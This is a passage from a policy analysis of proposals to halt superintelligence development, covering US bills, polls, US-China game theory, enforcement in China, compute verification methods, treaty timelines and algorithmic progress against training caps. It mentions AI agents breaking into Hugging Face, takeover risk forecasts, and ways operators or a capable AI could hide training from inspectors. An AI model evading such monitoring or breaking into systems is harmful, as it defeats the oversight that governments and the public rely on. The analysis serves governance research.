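Less demanding laws have a better chance of passing. One bipartisan bill would make developers keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. Another, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits and let the government intervene when a model posed a catastrophic risk. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to require audits and public disclosure when AI systems help build new models. Her version would override only weaker state laws, so a state such as California could go further. Her Republican co-sponsor has not yet agreed to the changes.

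Congress could also attach measures to bills that Trump would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin suggests using such bills to fund the institute that tests AI. None of this would ban superintelligence, but it could provide the inspectors and records a later ban would need.

Some people think the president could act without Congress. The AI Futures Project has argued that the US government could already make American companies slow down, with little preparation. A commenter replied that no existing law mentions training runs or limits on capability. The Supreme Court has ruled that one emergency powers act doesn't authorise peacetime tariffs. Another act is meant to increase factory production, and using it to restrict data centres would be a new use that reverses its purpose. The commenter estimated that a new law would take four to six years to produce an enforceable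 rule. Another commenter pointed out that Congress passed emergency laws within days of the September 2001 attacks, and that the government was already pressing AI companies without a law authorising it to do so.

This disagreement matters little while Trump is president, because he doesn't want to use such powers. His term ends in January 2029, the same year Plan A's fictional president makes a deal with China. A statutory ban before then would require Trump to change his mind or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto.

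Wiblin thinks it would take another shock at least as big as the Hugging Face break-in, and expects "ban superintelligence" to become the slogan afterwards because it is simple and intuitive. He warns that most of the legislators who then got involved would know much less about AI than those who work on it now. This is a good reason for ControlAI to write its bills and brief legislators before a crisis, and also a reason to settle the definitions now, because an angry Congress might pass whatever text was ready, even if it accidentally banned ordinary AI.

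### What voters have said

Americans are worried about AI, but the polls are weaker evidence of support for a ban than campaigners might hope. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans, including nearly 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development, and that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly while 2% think it is advancing too slowly. He gives neither the full questions nor the sample sizes, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

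The first result shows support for safety rules in general. A person who wanted only mandatory testing could give the same answer as one who wanted Sanders's bill. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast could also favor Amodei's pacing, a conditional treaty or a complete halt.

Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Because NBC combined the two subjects, the poll doesn't show how many voters were thinking about superintelligence, and they may have been thinking mainly about data centres. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that American communities voted on roughly 45 data-centre measures in November and passed about 33 restrictive ones, mostly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

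These voters might still help ControlAI. A politician who has promised to stand up to AI companies over electricity prices has less to fear from opposing them over superintelligence. But many of the complaints would disappear if the companies paid for their own power and built elsewhere. To learn whether voters would support going first, pollsters would have to ask whether the United States should ban superintelligence even if China did not, and how much economic growth people would give up for a ban.

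### How a ban might spread

The British and American bills, which appeared about two weeks apart, aren't evidence that one country's ban encourages another's. Neither country had a law for the other to imitate, and both bills followed the Hugging Face break-in. ControlAI had also been lobbying in both countries and had drafted a bill for each. So far, its campaign has won supporters and put one bill before a parliament. It hasn't persuaded a government with any influence over frontier AI to accept a ban, and no one has tested the later steps, in which the first law leads to others and then to a treaty.

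The Manchester summit could provide some evidence. If G20 members agree to binding limits on AI although Britain has no ban of its own, a national law was not a necessary first step. If they ask why Britain won't impose on DeepMind the limits it wants for everyone else, ControlAI's argument about credibility will look stronger. A vague statement of principles would be weak evidence either way, since Trump might have blocked anything firmer whatever Britain had done at home.

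A ban in a country with a major developer, such as Britain, would be a better test. It would show whether DeepMind stayed and complied or moved its most advanced work abroad, and whether another parliament used the law's text. If the work moved to the United States within a year, other governments would learn that going first loses investment without stopping the work. If DeepMind stayed and its parent company began asking Congress for matching rules, the ban would have started to spread as its supporters predict.

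Even that would not show whether the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, would follow. An American ban would be far more informative, because China would have to choose between stopping too and trying to take the lead. It would also be much more dangerous, since the United States would learn China's choice only after its own companies had stopped. This is a strong reason to negotiate with China while Congress is still debating a ban, and to write the law so that at least some of its restrictions depend on what China does.

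## Whether the United States and China would keep a halt

If the United States and China both agreed to stop and did, the halt would, under the roadmaps, still have to last while governments built the institutions that would make it stable. ControlAI allows 20 years for this, and MIRI's draft has no end date. At any point in that time, either government could decide it would do better to resume in secret.

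### What a government gains by racing

A simple model of a country's decision to keep or break a halt uses four quantities. Let W be the value to a country of winning a race to superintelligence, H the value of a halt that both countries keep, and L the loss in a catastrophe. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if one country races while the other has stopped.

If its rival has stopped, a country that keeps the halt gets H. If it races, it wins W with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so it can expect (1 − p)W − pL. It does better to keep the halt when

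p > (W − H)/(W + L).

Suppose, with invented values, that W = 10 and H = 5. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, the threshold is 5/110, or about 4.5%. If the loss would be 20, the threshold is 5/30, or about 17%. A government that put the risk at 10% would therefore keep the halt in the first case and break it in the second.

The plans and their critics differ mainly over p and L. For Scher and colleagues, the catastrophe is human extinction, and many people would set L far above 100 for that. If L were 1,000, a risk of 0.5% would justify stopping. Christiano puts the odds of a takeover at roughly even, well above any of these thresholds, although a country racing alone could be more careful than the competing companies he has in mind. Amodei thinks careful developers can greatly reduce the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor would put p close to zero for decades, and L would also be smaller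 if society could recover from most accidents.

President Trump seems to be near the low-risk end of the range. In Shenzhen in November 2026, he called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If that means he puts the risk at 1% and the loss at 100, he should race.

Governments can also change the other two values. Plan A raises H by letting both economies grow quickly during the slowdown, while the threats of sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* lower W. If H rose from 5 to 8, the threshold would fall from 17% to below 7%. That would be enough to persuade the government that put the risk at 10%, but it would do little to persuade one that put it at 1%.

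A halt is probably worth more to the country that is behind. If H were 7 for China and 3 for the United States, and a catastrophe meant a loss of 100, China would keep the halt at any risk above 2.7%, but the United States would keep it only at risks above 6.4%. This fits Plan A's assumption that China would accept an enforced tie, and it suggests that the United States might be harder to hold to one.

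### If the rival might race

The result changes if a government expects its rival to race. Suppose China thinks the United States will race whatever China does. Stopping would not protect China, because a catastrophe caused by American AI would kill Chinese people too. Unless a second racer adds to the danger, China faces the same risk of the loss L whether it races or stops, so the size of L does not affect its choice. China should then race, since it might win.

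A second racer would probably add to the danger, because each racer would have a reason to skip precautions. The table is based on the assumptions that a second racer raises the risk by a fifth, that the two racers are equally likely to win, and that the loser gets nothing. It uses W = 10, H = 5 and L = 100.

| Risk of catastrophe | Choice | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% with one racer, 12% with two | Halt | 5 | −10 |
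| | Race | −1 | −7.6 |
| 5% with one racer, 6% with two | Halt | 5 | −5 |
| | Race | 4.5 | −1.3 |

At both levels of risk, a country does best by copying its rival. A halt can last if each country expects the other to keep it, but a race can be just as stable, even though both would be better off stopping.

At the higher of the two risk levels, a country should keep the halt unless it thinks there is more than a 71% chance that its rival is racing; at the lower level, the threshold is 12%. These thresholds also depend on how bad the country thinks losing would be. If an American president thought a Chinese victory would be a disaster worth −50 instead of 0, the 71% threshold would fall to 19%.

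Governments need the best verification if they worry only moderately about AI or are terrified of losing to their rival. People who agree with MIRI might keep a halt with only rough inspections, but the officials who would decide, at least in the present US government, would need to be nearly certain that China was complying.

The calculation treats each country as one person making one choice, but a 20-year halt would have to survive several changes of leader. Companies and local officials could also break the halt without asking national leaders.

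### Enforcing a halt inside China

One entrant in Apart Research's competition on *A Narrow Path* looked at how the plan would work inside China and found four assumptions doubtful.

ControlAI assumes that regulators can be independent. In China, companies, local governments and the Communist Party can pressure a regulator, and the critic expects it to give way gradually by accepting misleading tests and understated reports of training runs. The critic's examples include attempts to regulate the power sector independently in the early 2000s and the share sale planned by Ant Group, a financial technology company, in 2020. The critic also cites *State of AI Safety in China* (2025), which describes enforcement of the country's AI rules as uneven and carried out in campaigns.

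The Ant case also shows how much Chinese regulators can do when the leadership supports them. They stopped what would have been the largest share sale in history two days before trading was due to begin. A regulator that depends on the Party is therefore a problem mainly if the Party doesn't want to enforce the halt.

Local enforcement is the next weak point. Beijing rewards local leaders for growth and investment, so a province with a successful AI company has reason to delay inspections or filter what they find. The critic's examples are iFlytek, an AI company with strong backing in Anhui province, and the cloud computing centres in Guizhou. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong similarly under-reported emissions and switched off monitors to protect local industry, until the central government sent its own inspectors.

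The companies might not comply either. ControlAI expects them to police themselves partly through internal committees and reviews, as Western drug companies do, but the critic thinks Chinese companies often get around such controls. The shopping company Pinduoduo, for example, released apps that exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with competitors, and its internal overseers were too weak to prevent it. An AI company could similarly mislead its reviewers, or use chips the regulator doesn't know about.

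Finally, China's reasons for staying in the treaty might not last. It has more to lose by leaving while it depends on foreign chips than it will once it can make enough good chips of its own. Both governments might then begin to wonder whether building superintelligence first would be better than keeping the treaty. The critic expects this to be the biggest obstacle for any ambitious AI treaty, and notes that the United States can already supply its own chips.

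The critic suggests that the treaty require competent regulators whose work outsiders can check, rather than independent ones. The model is China's civil nuclear industry, whose regulators belong to Party-led ministries but work alongside IAEA inspectors. Providing training and equipment to local officials would give the international body a tactful way to monitor them. Party committees already sit inside technology companies and research institutes, and Beijing could tell them to enforce the limits. To keep China interested, the critic says, the treaty should offer access to chips and markets, senior positions in GUARD, exclusive use of tested models and an early promise to share the profits of AGI. It should also impose sanctions for leaving.

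These would help if Beijing wanted the halt and had trouble enforcing it, but much less if it wanted to cheat, because regulators, local officials and Party committees would then all help to hide the work. The nuclear precedent is limited in the same way, since China, as a recognised nuclear power, chooses which civil sites to open to the IAEA and keeps its weapons programme closed. An AI treaty would have to cover both civilian and military AI work.

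A US president might also try to cheat, although American courts, journalists and employees would make a large project harder to hide. The critic thinks the United States and its leading companies may currently be a bigger obstacle to AI governance than China, and warns that treating China as incapable of complying could ruin negotiations before they begin.

### Who gives up an advantage first

Two governments that wanted a halt could still fail to agree on the order of the steps. In 1946, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to put atomic energy under an international authority. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once inspections and controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. Neither side would surrender its advantage on a promise that the other would follow, and the talks ended in deadlock.

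Under the roadmaps, both countries would trade away advantages, though the order varies by roadmap. The United States has better chips and a lead in AI, while China has secrecy about what it has built and where. Neither country has to destroy a superintelligence, because none exists yet.

The MAGIC papers allow a leading country to cap its own training before it invites others to sign, which is close to what the United States refused to do in 1946. *A Narrow Path* calls for national laws and an international agreement in the same phase, and mostly doesn't specify which should come first. Aguirre also proposes that the United States go first, but with a step that would lose it only some time if other countries didn't follow.

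MIRI's agreement would bind both countries on the same day, so neither would have to stop first. But finding the smaller clusters could take two years, and until then American companies would have stopped without knowing whether smuggled chips were still running in China. China would also have a complaint, because it would be revealing the locations of its data centres to a rival that might later bomb them, and it could never make that information secret again.

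Plan A has the most developed answer, because the two countries make most of their concessions at the same time and each can punish the other for leaving. The exception is its publication rule, under which the United States would permanently lose much of its lead, even if China left a year later.

A treaty could reduce the problem by leaving these permanent concessions until last. Each government could start by opening to inspection a few data centres whose locations the other already knows, with each adding the same number every few months. Publication of research could wait until inspections had worked for some time. This would be slower, and companies might have to keep their largest training runs on hold before anyone could fully check that they were doing so.

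### What inspectors can check now

Inspectors would have to confirm what the declared chips were doing and that there were no undeclared ones. Research in 2025 and 2026 has made more progress on the first task.

Power use is one of the easiest things to measure, because instruments can do it without touching the chips or seeing a company's code. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computation such measurements could miss, as a percentage of the capacity the operator had declared. On Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, the measurements alone could miss 116% in the worst case. An operator who deliberately disguised the work could hide at least 41%. When inspectors could also rerun the declared work and the treaty restricted the operator as far as possible, the figure fell to 5.9%.

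Whether 0.059 is good enough depends on the cap. In a data centre with 10,000 A100s, it would equal the work of 590 chips. At full speed, these would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two months and Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ in around 170 years. A strict cap therefore requires much better inspection than a loose one, although even the loose cap would be harder to check in the largest data centres because they have so many chips.

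Instruments can also measure the electrical current entering a single chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used recordings from an Nvidia H200 that included training hidden inside ordinary work serving a model to users. This is the right kind of test for a treaty, since companies would keep serving existing models during a halt. But it covered only one type of chip in one cooperative laboratory, and conditions would be very different in a large data centre whose owner was trying to deceive inspectors.

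*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking the data that enters and leaves a data centre. A device records the time and a hash of all the traffic. A hash is a short code computed from the data, and in practice nobody can recover the data from it. If inspectors later ask about a certain hour, the operator must show that the declared work matches the recorded traffic. This could suit the United States and China well, because neither would have to trust a processor made by the other. Inspectors would still have to decide whether the declared work was allowed, and the method would not find an undeclared data centre.

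### What needs new hardware

Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that can produce a signed record of what it has run. A company could eventually use one to prove that its training had stayed below a limit without showing inspectors its data or its model.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that this still needs research before governments could rely on it for AI chips. As of April 2026, the available versions did not work across several AI chips at once, and the largest training runs use thousands. Proving which model produced a given answer is easier. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that companies could comply with a rule requiring such proof within two to three years, since cloud providers already have most of the technology.

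That estimate is for an ordinary national regulator, and a treaty would be much more demanding. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that a government might organise its chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users to deceive inspectors together. A seal that protects a bank's data from a dishonest cloud company might not stop the chip's manufacturer from tampering with it. Hardly anyone was working on this in early 2025. One programme for secure AI hardware received $4.1 million in 2024, and funders announced another $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025.

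Engineers would have to build and test the devices, have the best available attackers try to defeat them, and only then mass-produce them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using an international competition or intelligence agencies for the attacks. Alexander's estimate of one or two years for Plan A's monitoring equipment seems optimistic if it includes all this work. Scher and colleagues' estimate of two to five years for secure controls on chips is more plausible. On that estimate, a halt that began in 2027 would depend on inspectors, cameras and fairly crude measurements until between 2029 and 2032.

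In the meantime, inspectors could have chips turned off when they can't verify what the chips are doing, as MIRI's draft requires. Measurements that can't reliably distinguish training a model from serving it can still show that a machine is idle, so a complete shutdown at declared sites is easy to check today. Activities that governments would want to allow, such as running ChatGPT, are harder to check, and both countries would have to decide how much doubt they would accept to keep them.

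Undeclared chips are the more serious gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips because spotting a secret data centre from outside appears difficult. The United States can estimate how many advanced chips its own companies have sold, but it would need access to Chinese factories to count the chips made there. Without that access, it will know less about China's total supply as China makes more of its own chips. The paper also warns that it may be very hard to design checks that a highly capable AI could not defeat. This is a reason to prefer an early halt over Plan A, under which inspectors would have to keep control while AIs became as good as the best human experts.

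### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have started to talk about AI, though not about a halt. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round of talks in September 2026, as part of the trade negotiations. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed at their summit later that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November.

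Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the two countries could report AI incidents to each other, each government would need a domestic system that made companies report serious ones. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and would probably need technical staff to pass them on. He thought one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if agents like those that attacked Hugging Face got into a Chinese power grid and China had to decide whether the United States had sent them.

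When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should make sure AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it.

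The agreement is useful as a shared principle, but it is weak evidence about whether the United States and China would keep a halt, because neither country gives up much by honoring it. Generals have their own reasons for not wanting a machine to start a war, and both countries can keep the promise while building more powerful AI as fast as they like.

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News. Neither government seems to have announced any result by early December. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. A future inspectorate could use those methods, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China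 AI safety talks*. Chan also thought Trump was willing to talk because he was confident of the American lead. If so, a Chinese advance could end the talks just as they became more urgent.

Competition over chips has continued alongside the diplomacy. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's use of advanced chips in data centres abroad, and Beijing objected. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they can buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own supply. He believes China is many years behind in that effort.

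If Bessent is right, the United States can still offer chips as a reward for keeping a treaty, but the offer will lose value each year, so a president who wanted to use it would do better to make it soon. The small number of orders may also mean that Beijing is already discouraging purchases so that nobody can use chips to pressure it, which would make the offer less valuable even now.

### China's organisation for AI

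China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) named Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founding members and did not mention the United States.

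The organisation's stated aims are to promote cooperation and make AI safe, fair and beneficial. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi presented it as an answer to the demands of the Global South, and that UN Secretary-General António Guterres said a handful of countries or companies could not be left to govern AI. Guterres's principle is hard to reconcile with MIRI's agreement, in which two countries would write the rules.

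These aims do not require members to limit training or admit inspectors, so the organisation is not an early version of the agency the roadmaps propose. The United States would be unlikely to accept inspections run from Shanghai, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

Such an organization could still help bring other countries into a halt. Many governments have no prospect of building superintelligence and mainly want access to useful AI, which the organization could help distribute. It also shows that China wants a leading role in international AI governance. Negotiators could offer China such a role, such as joint leadership of the treaty's technical body, in return for accepting inspections. The United States would give up some influence, but unlike an offer of chips, this one would keep its value after Chinese factories caught up.

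### What would settle the question

A trial of inspections would provide the best evidence for its cost. Each country could open one large data centre to the other's experts for six months, while a separate team from the host country tried to hide forbidden training at times the inspectors didn't know. The two governments could then count how much of the hidden training the inspectors had missed. If inspectors regularly missed enough to break the cap, a halt would need better hardware or many more chips switched off. If they missed very little, sceptics in both capitals would have less reason to suspect the other side, at least at declared sites. If either government refused to hold the trial, that would also be evidence about whether it would keep a halt.

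The incident channel could show whether the two governments will share unwelcome news with each other. So far, most news of AI break-ins has come from companies and the victims. If an American company's AI agents entered a Chinese network and the US government warned China before China discovered it, that would be better evidence of good faith than another statement about human control.

Governments also need to know whether they agree on the danger. American and Chinese scientists could study the same incidents and models, then separately estimate the chance that a country racing alone would cause a catastrophe. If both put it at 30%, even fairly poor verification might be enough to sustain the halt. But the United States would still have a reason to leave, even with perfect inspections, if the American estimate were 1%.

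None of this would show how leaders behave when they believe they are close to winning. The nearest test would be for both countries to stop training above Aguirre's limit for three months, with inspectors at the largest data centres. They would give up much less than under MIRI's agreement, and either country could resume quickly if it caught the other cheating.

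## Whether the timetables hold

A halt has to begin before anyone builds superintelligence and last until the work of the later phases is done. The plans make very different assumptions about how soon it must begin and how long it must last.

| Plan | Published | Assumed start | Length of the halt | Limit on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC and its treaty | October 2023 | Late 2024 | Until an agency has evidence that going further is safe | 10²⁴ FLOP, to fall over time |
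| ControlAI's plan | October 2024 | Immediately | 20 years | Licences above certain sizes |
| Aguirre's limits | March 2025 | At once, when the US government asks | Until countries agree to lift the cap | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| MIRI's agreement | November 2025 | No date | Unlimited | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Plan A | July 2026 | 2029 | About a year, then a slowdown until 2040 | A ceiling on capability |

The date in the MAGIC papers has passed, and governments did not immediately act on *A Narrow Path*. The AI Futures Project chose 2029 because its story needed dates, but it would like governments to act sooner.

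### How long treaties take

Nearly all the plans eventually need a treaty. Governments have taken anything from under two years to 17 to bring comparable ones into force.

| Treaty | Formal talks began | Signed | In force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 1¾ years |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 4½ years |
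| START | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | 12½ years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 17 years |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is timed from the first American draft, and the Chemical Weapons Convention from a working group in Geneva. START was also unlucky, because the Soviet Union broke up five months after signing it.

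The two fastest treaties built on earlier work. New START replaced a treaty under which American and Russian inspectors had been visiting each other's missile bases for almost 15 years. The Montreal Protocol followed a framework convention and several years of talks about ozone. Even the Non-Proliferation Treaty could rely on the IAEA, founded in 1957. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that no such body exists for AI, so the treaty would have to create one.

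If formal talks on a halt began in January 2027, a treaty that took as long as New START would take effect in autumn 2028. One that took as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect in mid-2031, and one that took as long as START in mid-2039. The January 2027 start is optimistic, since the American and Chinese governments have not begun to negotiate a halt.

Governments can reach agreement faster if they leave out the hardest part. After almost five years of arguing about a test ban, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks in July 1963 by allowing underground tests to continue. The treaty took effect that October. Scher and colleagues say underground tests were exempted because they were difficult to detect.

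An AI treaty could similarly begin with the largest data centres. A training run at Aguirre's cap would take about 130,000 H100s three months at full speed, and Scher and colleagues think data centres with more than 100,000 are hard to hide. The two governments could therefore agree on his cap before they had found every small cluster. MIRI's cap would be much harder to adopt this way, because about 130 H100s could exceed it in three months.

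### How soon governments might need one

The fast forecasts leave little time even for a quick treaty. In lectures in November 2026, Christiano said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to 12 months. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited independent forecasters whose median dates for AI that automates AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033.

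Other people expect much more time. In the 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite on the risk of extinction, AI researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The respondents hadn't seen the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, so many would probably choose earlier dates now. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect decades of gradual change.

One reader of Davidson's critique of Plan A, published by Forethought, gave a technical reason for doubting the fast forecasts. Today's language models produce ideas quickly, but they acquire deep new skills only when developers train the next model, which is slow. Even if AI generated ideas a hundred times faster than people, research would still have to wait for this training. Another reader replied that current models might already be clever enough to invent a better way of learning. The first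 reader's argument would fail if they did, though nobody has shown that they can.

Progress could also slow if companies can't keep increasing their chip purchases at the same pace. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied METR's "time horizon", the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. It has grown exponentially since 2019, along with the computation used in training. Whitfill and colleagues derive that growth in the horizon should be proportional to growth in computation, so a shortage of money or electricity would slow both. However, their model excludes the possibility that AI could accelerate its own progress through better software alone. Fast forecasters are worried about this possibility, so the model cannot show that they are wrong.

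If Kokotajlo's forecast is right, only a treaty as quick as New START would arrive before AI automates AI research, and only by a few months. Plan A's deal would come too late to prevent that automation, and even in the AI Futures Project's own story it comes "only in the nick of time". If the survey is right, even a treaty that took 12½ years, as START did, would arrive soon enough.

Governments don't know which forecast to believe, so they need a step they can take without a treaty. Aguirre's plan starts with one, a request from the US government. ControlAI's national laws could also come before a treaty, but legislatures would have to pass them. MIRI's training limits begin only when the agreement does, which makes its plan the most vulnerable to slow negotiations.

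### How long a fixed cap lasts

To see how quickly better algorithms would erode a cap, suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor r each year. After t years, a model trained at a cap C will be as capable as one that would have needed C × rᵗ at the start. It will match a model that originally needed D after

t = ln(D/C) / ln r years.

The largest published estimate of training computation, Epoch AI's figure of about 5×10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, is a useful marker for D. Aguirre's cap is twice as high, so it would have permitted Grok 4 from the first day. MIRI's cap is one five-hundredth of the estimate. The table shows how long better algorithms would take to make up that factor of 500, and how much research would have to slow down for this to take 20 years.

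| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time to make up a factor of 500 | Slowdown needed for 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.7 years | 72% |
| 6-fold | 3.5 years | 83% |
| 16-fold | 2.2 years | 89% |

To last 20 years, the yearly factor would have to stay below about 1.36.

Scher and colleagues take the threefold rate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Ho and colleagues compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed for the same performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. Developers would make up the factor of 500 in 3.7 years at the fast end of that range and in 10.5 years at the slow end. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predicted text, which is an imperfect guide to how well AI agents write software or break into computers.

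The two higher rates allow for progress having sped up since then. A sixfold fall is slightly faster than the top of the range from Ho and colleagues. A 16-fold fall would result if research went two and a half times as fast as in the threefold case. That isn't far-fetched, given METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks roughly doubled in speed within a year. If algorithms alone were responsible for that speedup, the threefold rate would become ninefold, but some of it may have come from more computation.

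These dates mark roughly when a developer obeying the cap could start to build something better than Grok 4. A halt would not fail on those dates, because Grok 4 was not a superintelligence and MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing models. If a dangerous model would need ten times as much computation as Grok 4 with the same methods, a cap would last another 2.1 years at the threefold rate, or another 4.2 years if the model would need 100 times as much.

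By the same calculation, MIRI's cap is a thousand times stricter than Aguirre's but gives only 6.3 extra years if algorithmic efficiency triples each year. An extremely strict cap is therefore a poor substitute for slower algorithmic progress.

Delay also reduces the margin. MIRI based its cap on the algorithms of mid-2025. If the agreement took effect at the start of 2029, progress at the threefold rate would already have cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 47, leaving about two years before models at the cap caught up with Grok 4. At the sixfold rate, no time would be left. Scher and colleagues accept that models at the cap would become more capable before the agreement began, and would let negotiators choose a different cap. At the threefold rate, the cap would have to be about 2×10²² FLOP to be as strict in 2029 as it would have been in mid-2025.

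### Lowering the cap

Miotti, Aguirre and MIRI would all let an international body lower the limits as algorithms improved. MIRI's review conferences would meet only every three years. At the threefold yearly rate, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 27 in that time, but MIRI's technical body could propose changes between conferences.

This would work for a while. If Aguirre's agency cut his cap by a factor of three each year, the cap would take more than six years to reach MIRI's present limit. At first, the runs the agency had to forbid would need large data centres, so inspectors could find them.

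MIRI's starting point leaves less room to lower the limits. To keep pace, its technical body would also have to lower the size above which it supervised chip clusters, from 16 H100s to a single H100 in about two and a half years. After five years, the limit would be less powerful than a good gaming graphics card. Scher and colleagues say ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt governments could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try.

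After 20 years of such cuts, the cap would be about 3×10¹⁴ FLOP, which one H100 can perform in a third of a second. Nobody could enforce a cap that low, so a government that wants a 20-year halt has to slow algorithmic progress, unless progress slows by itself.

### Whether progress would slow during a halt

Ho and colleagues measured the rate over a period when companies were rapidly buying more chips. Researchers used many of those chips for experiments, so a halt that made computation scarce should slow them down, though how much is disputed.

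Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes that better algorithms depend on investment in computation. If that held during a halt, progress would tail off once the computation used for AI stopped growing. But the model describes a period of steady growth and may not predict what researchers would do after a sudden stop.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for a world in which AI can do all AI research. With a fixed number of chips, companies could run only so many experiments at once, and training each new generation of models might take months. But better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs and make training faster, so the researchers think these limits might not prevent an explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* goes further and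 argues there is a good chance that a shortage of computation would not slow progress until the late stages.

Some work also takes time no matter how many chips are available. A commenter on Davidson's article made this point against his estimate that an explosion in 2040 might take less than a day. An experiment that takes a week cannot produce its result on the first day. This is a reason to distrust the most extreme speeds, but it doesn't show that progress would be slow enough for a 20-year halt.

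The timetables depend heavily on whether researchers can discover important improvements with small models, a question that Henry Josephson, who manages research at the University of Chicago's XLab, considers central to the debate. Josephson explains in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that some improvements may work in a small model and carry over to a large one, while others may show their value only at large scale. A cap on scale would keep researchers from finding the second kind but do little to stop them from finding the first.

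The cap in MIRI's draft wouldn't have prevented the invention of the transformer, which weakens the case for relying on a cap. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, estimates that training the larger of its two main models took only 2.3×10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a four-hundredth of what the draft would let anyone use without approval. A cluster just small enough to escape supervision could repeat that training run more than 400 times a week. Researchers needed far more computation to learn how much the transformer could do, so the cap might still have delayed its effects.

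MIRI proposes banning the research itself. Scher and colleagues would start by restricting publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. This would surely slow research, but a 20-year halt under MIRI's original cap would require progress to slow by 72% from the threefold rate. Even then, a single improvement as large as the transformer's estimated 7.2-fold gain would use up more than six of the 20 years.

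### More computation after training

An engineer can let a finished model compute for longer, improve its instructions, or have several copies check one another's work, and a training cap restricts none of this.

MIRI's draft lists the methods that developers use to create advanced models, but leaves out those that don't change a model's weights, such as prompting. Its technical body would test whether new prompts made old models much more capable. If they did, the body could tighten other limits, but it could not easily withdraw prompts that people already knew.

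Aguirre's speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second would stop a system from doing years of work in an afternoon, but in 116 days the system could still use 10²⁷ FLOP on a problem, as much computation as its developer had used to train it.

Nobody knows how much a model trained under a strict cap can improve by thinking for longer. A weak model may gain little if it keeps making the same mistake. Existing models are a bigger concern, because governments would probably let companies keep using the best ones, which are already much more capable than anything trained at MIRI's limit would be.

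### Caps or research bans

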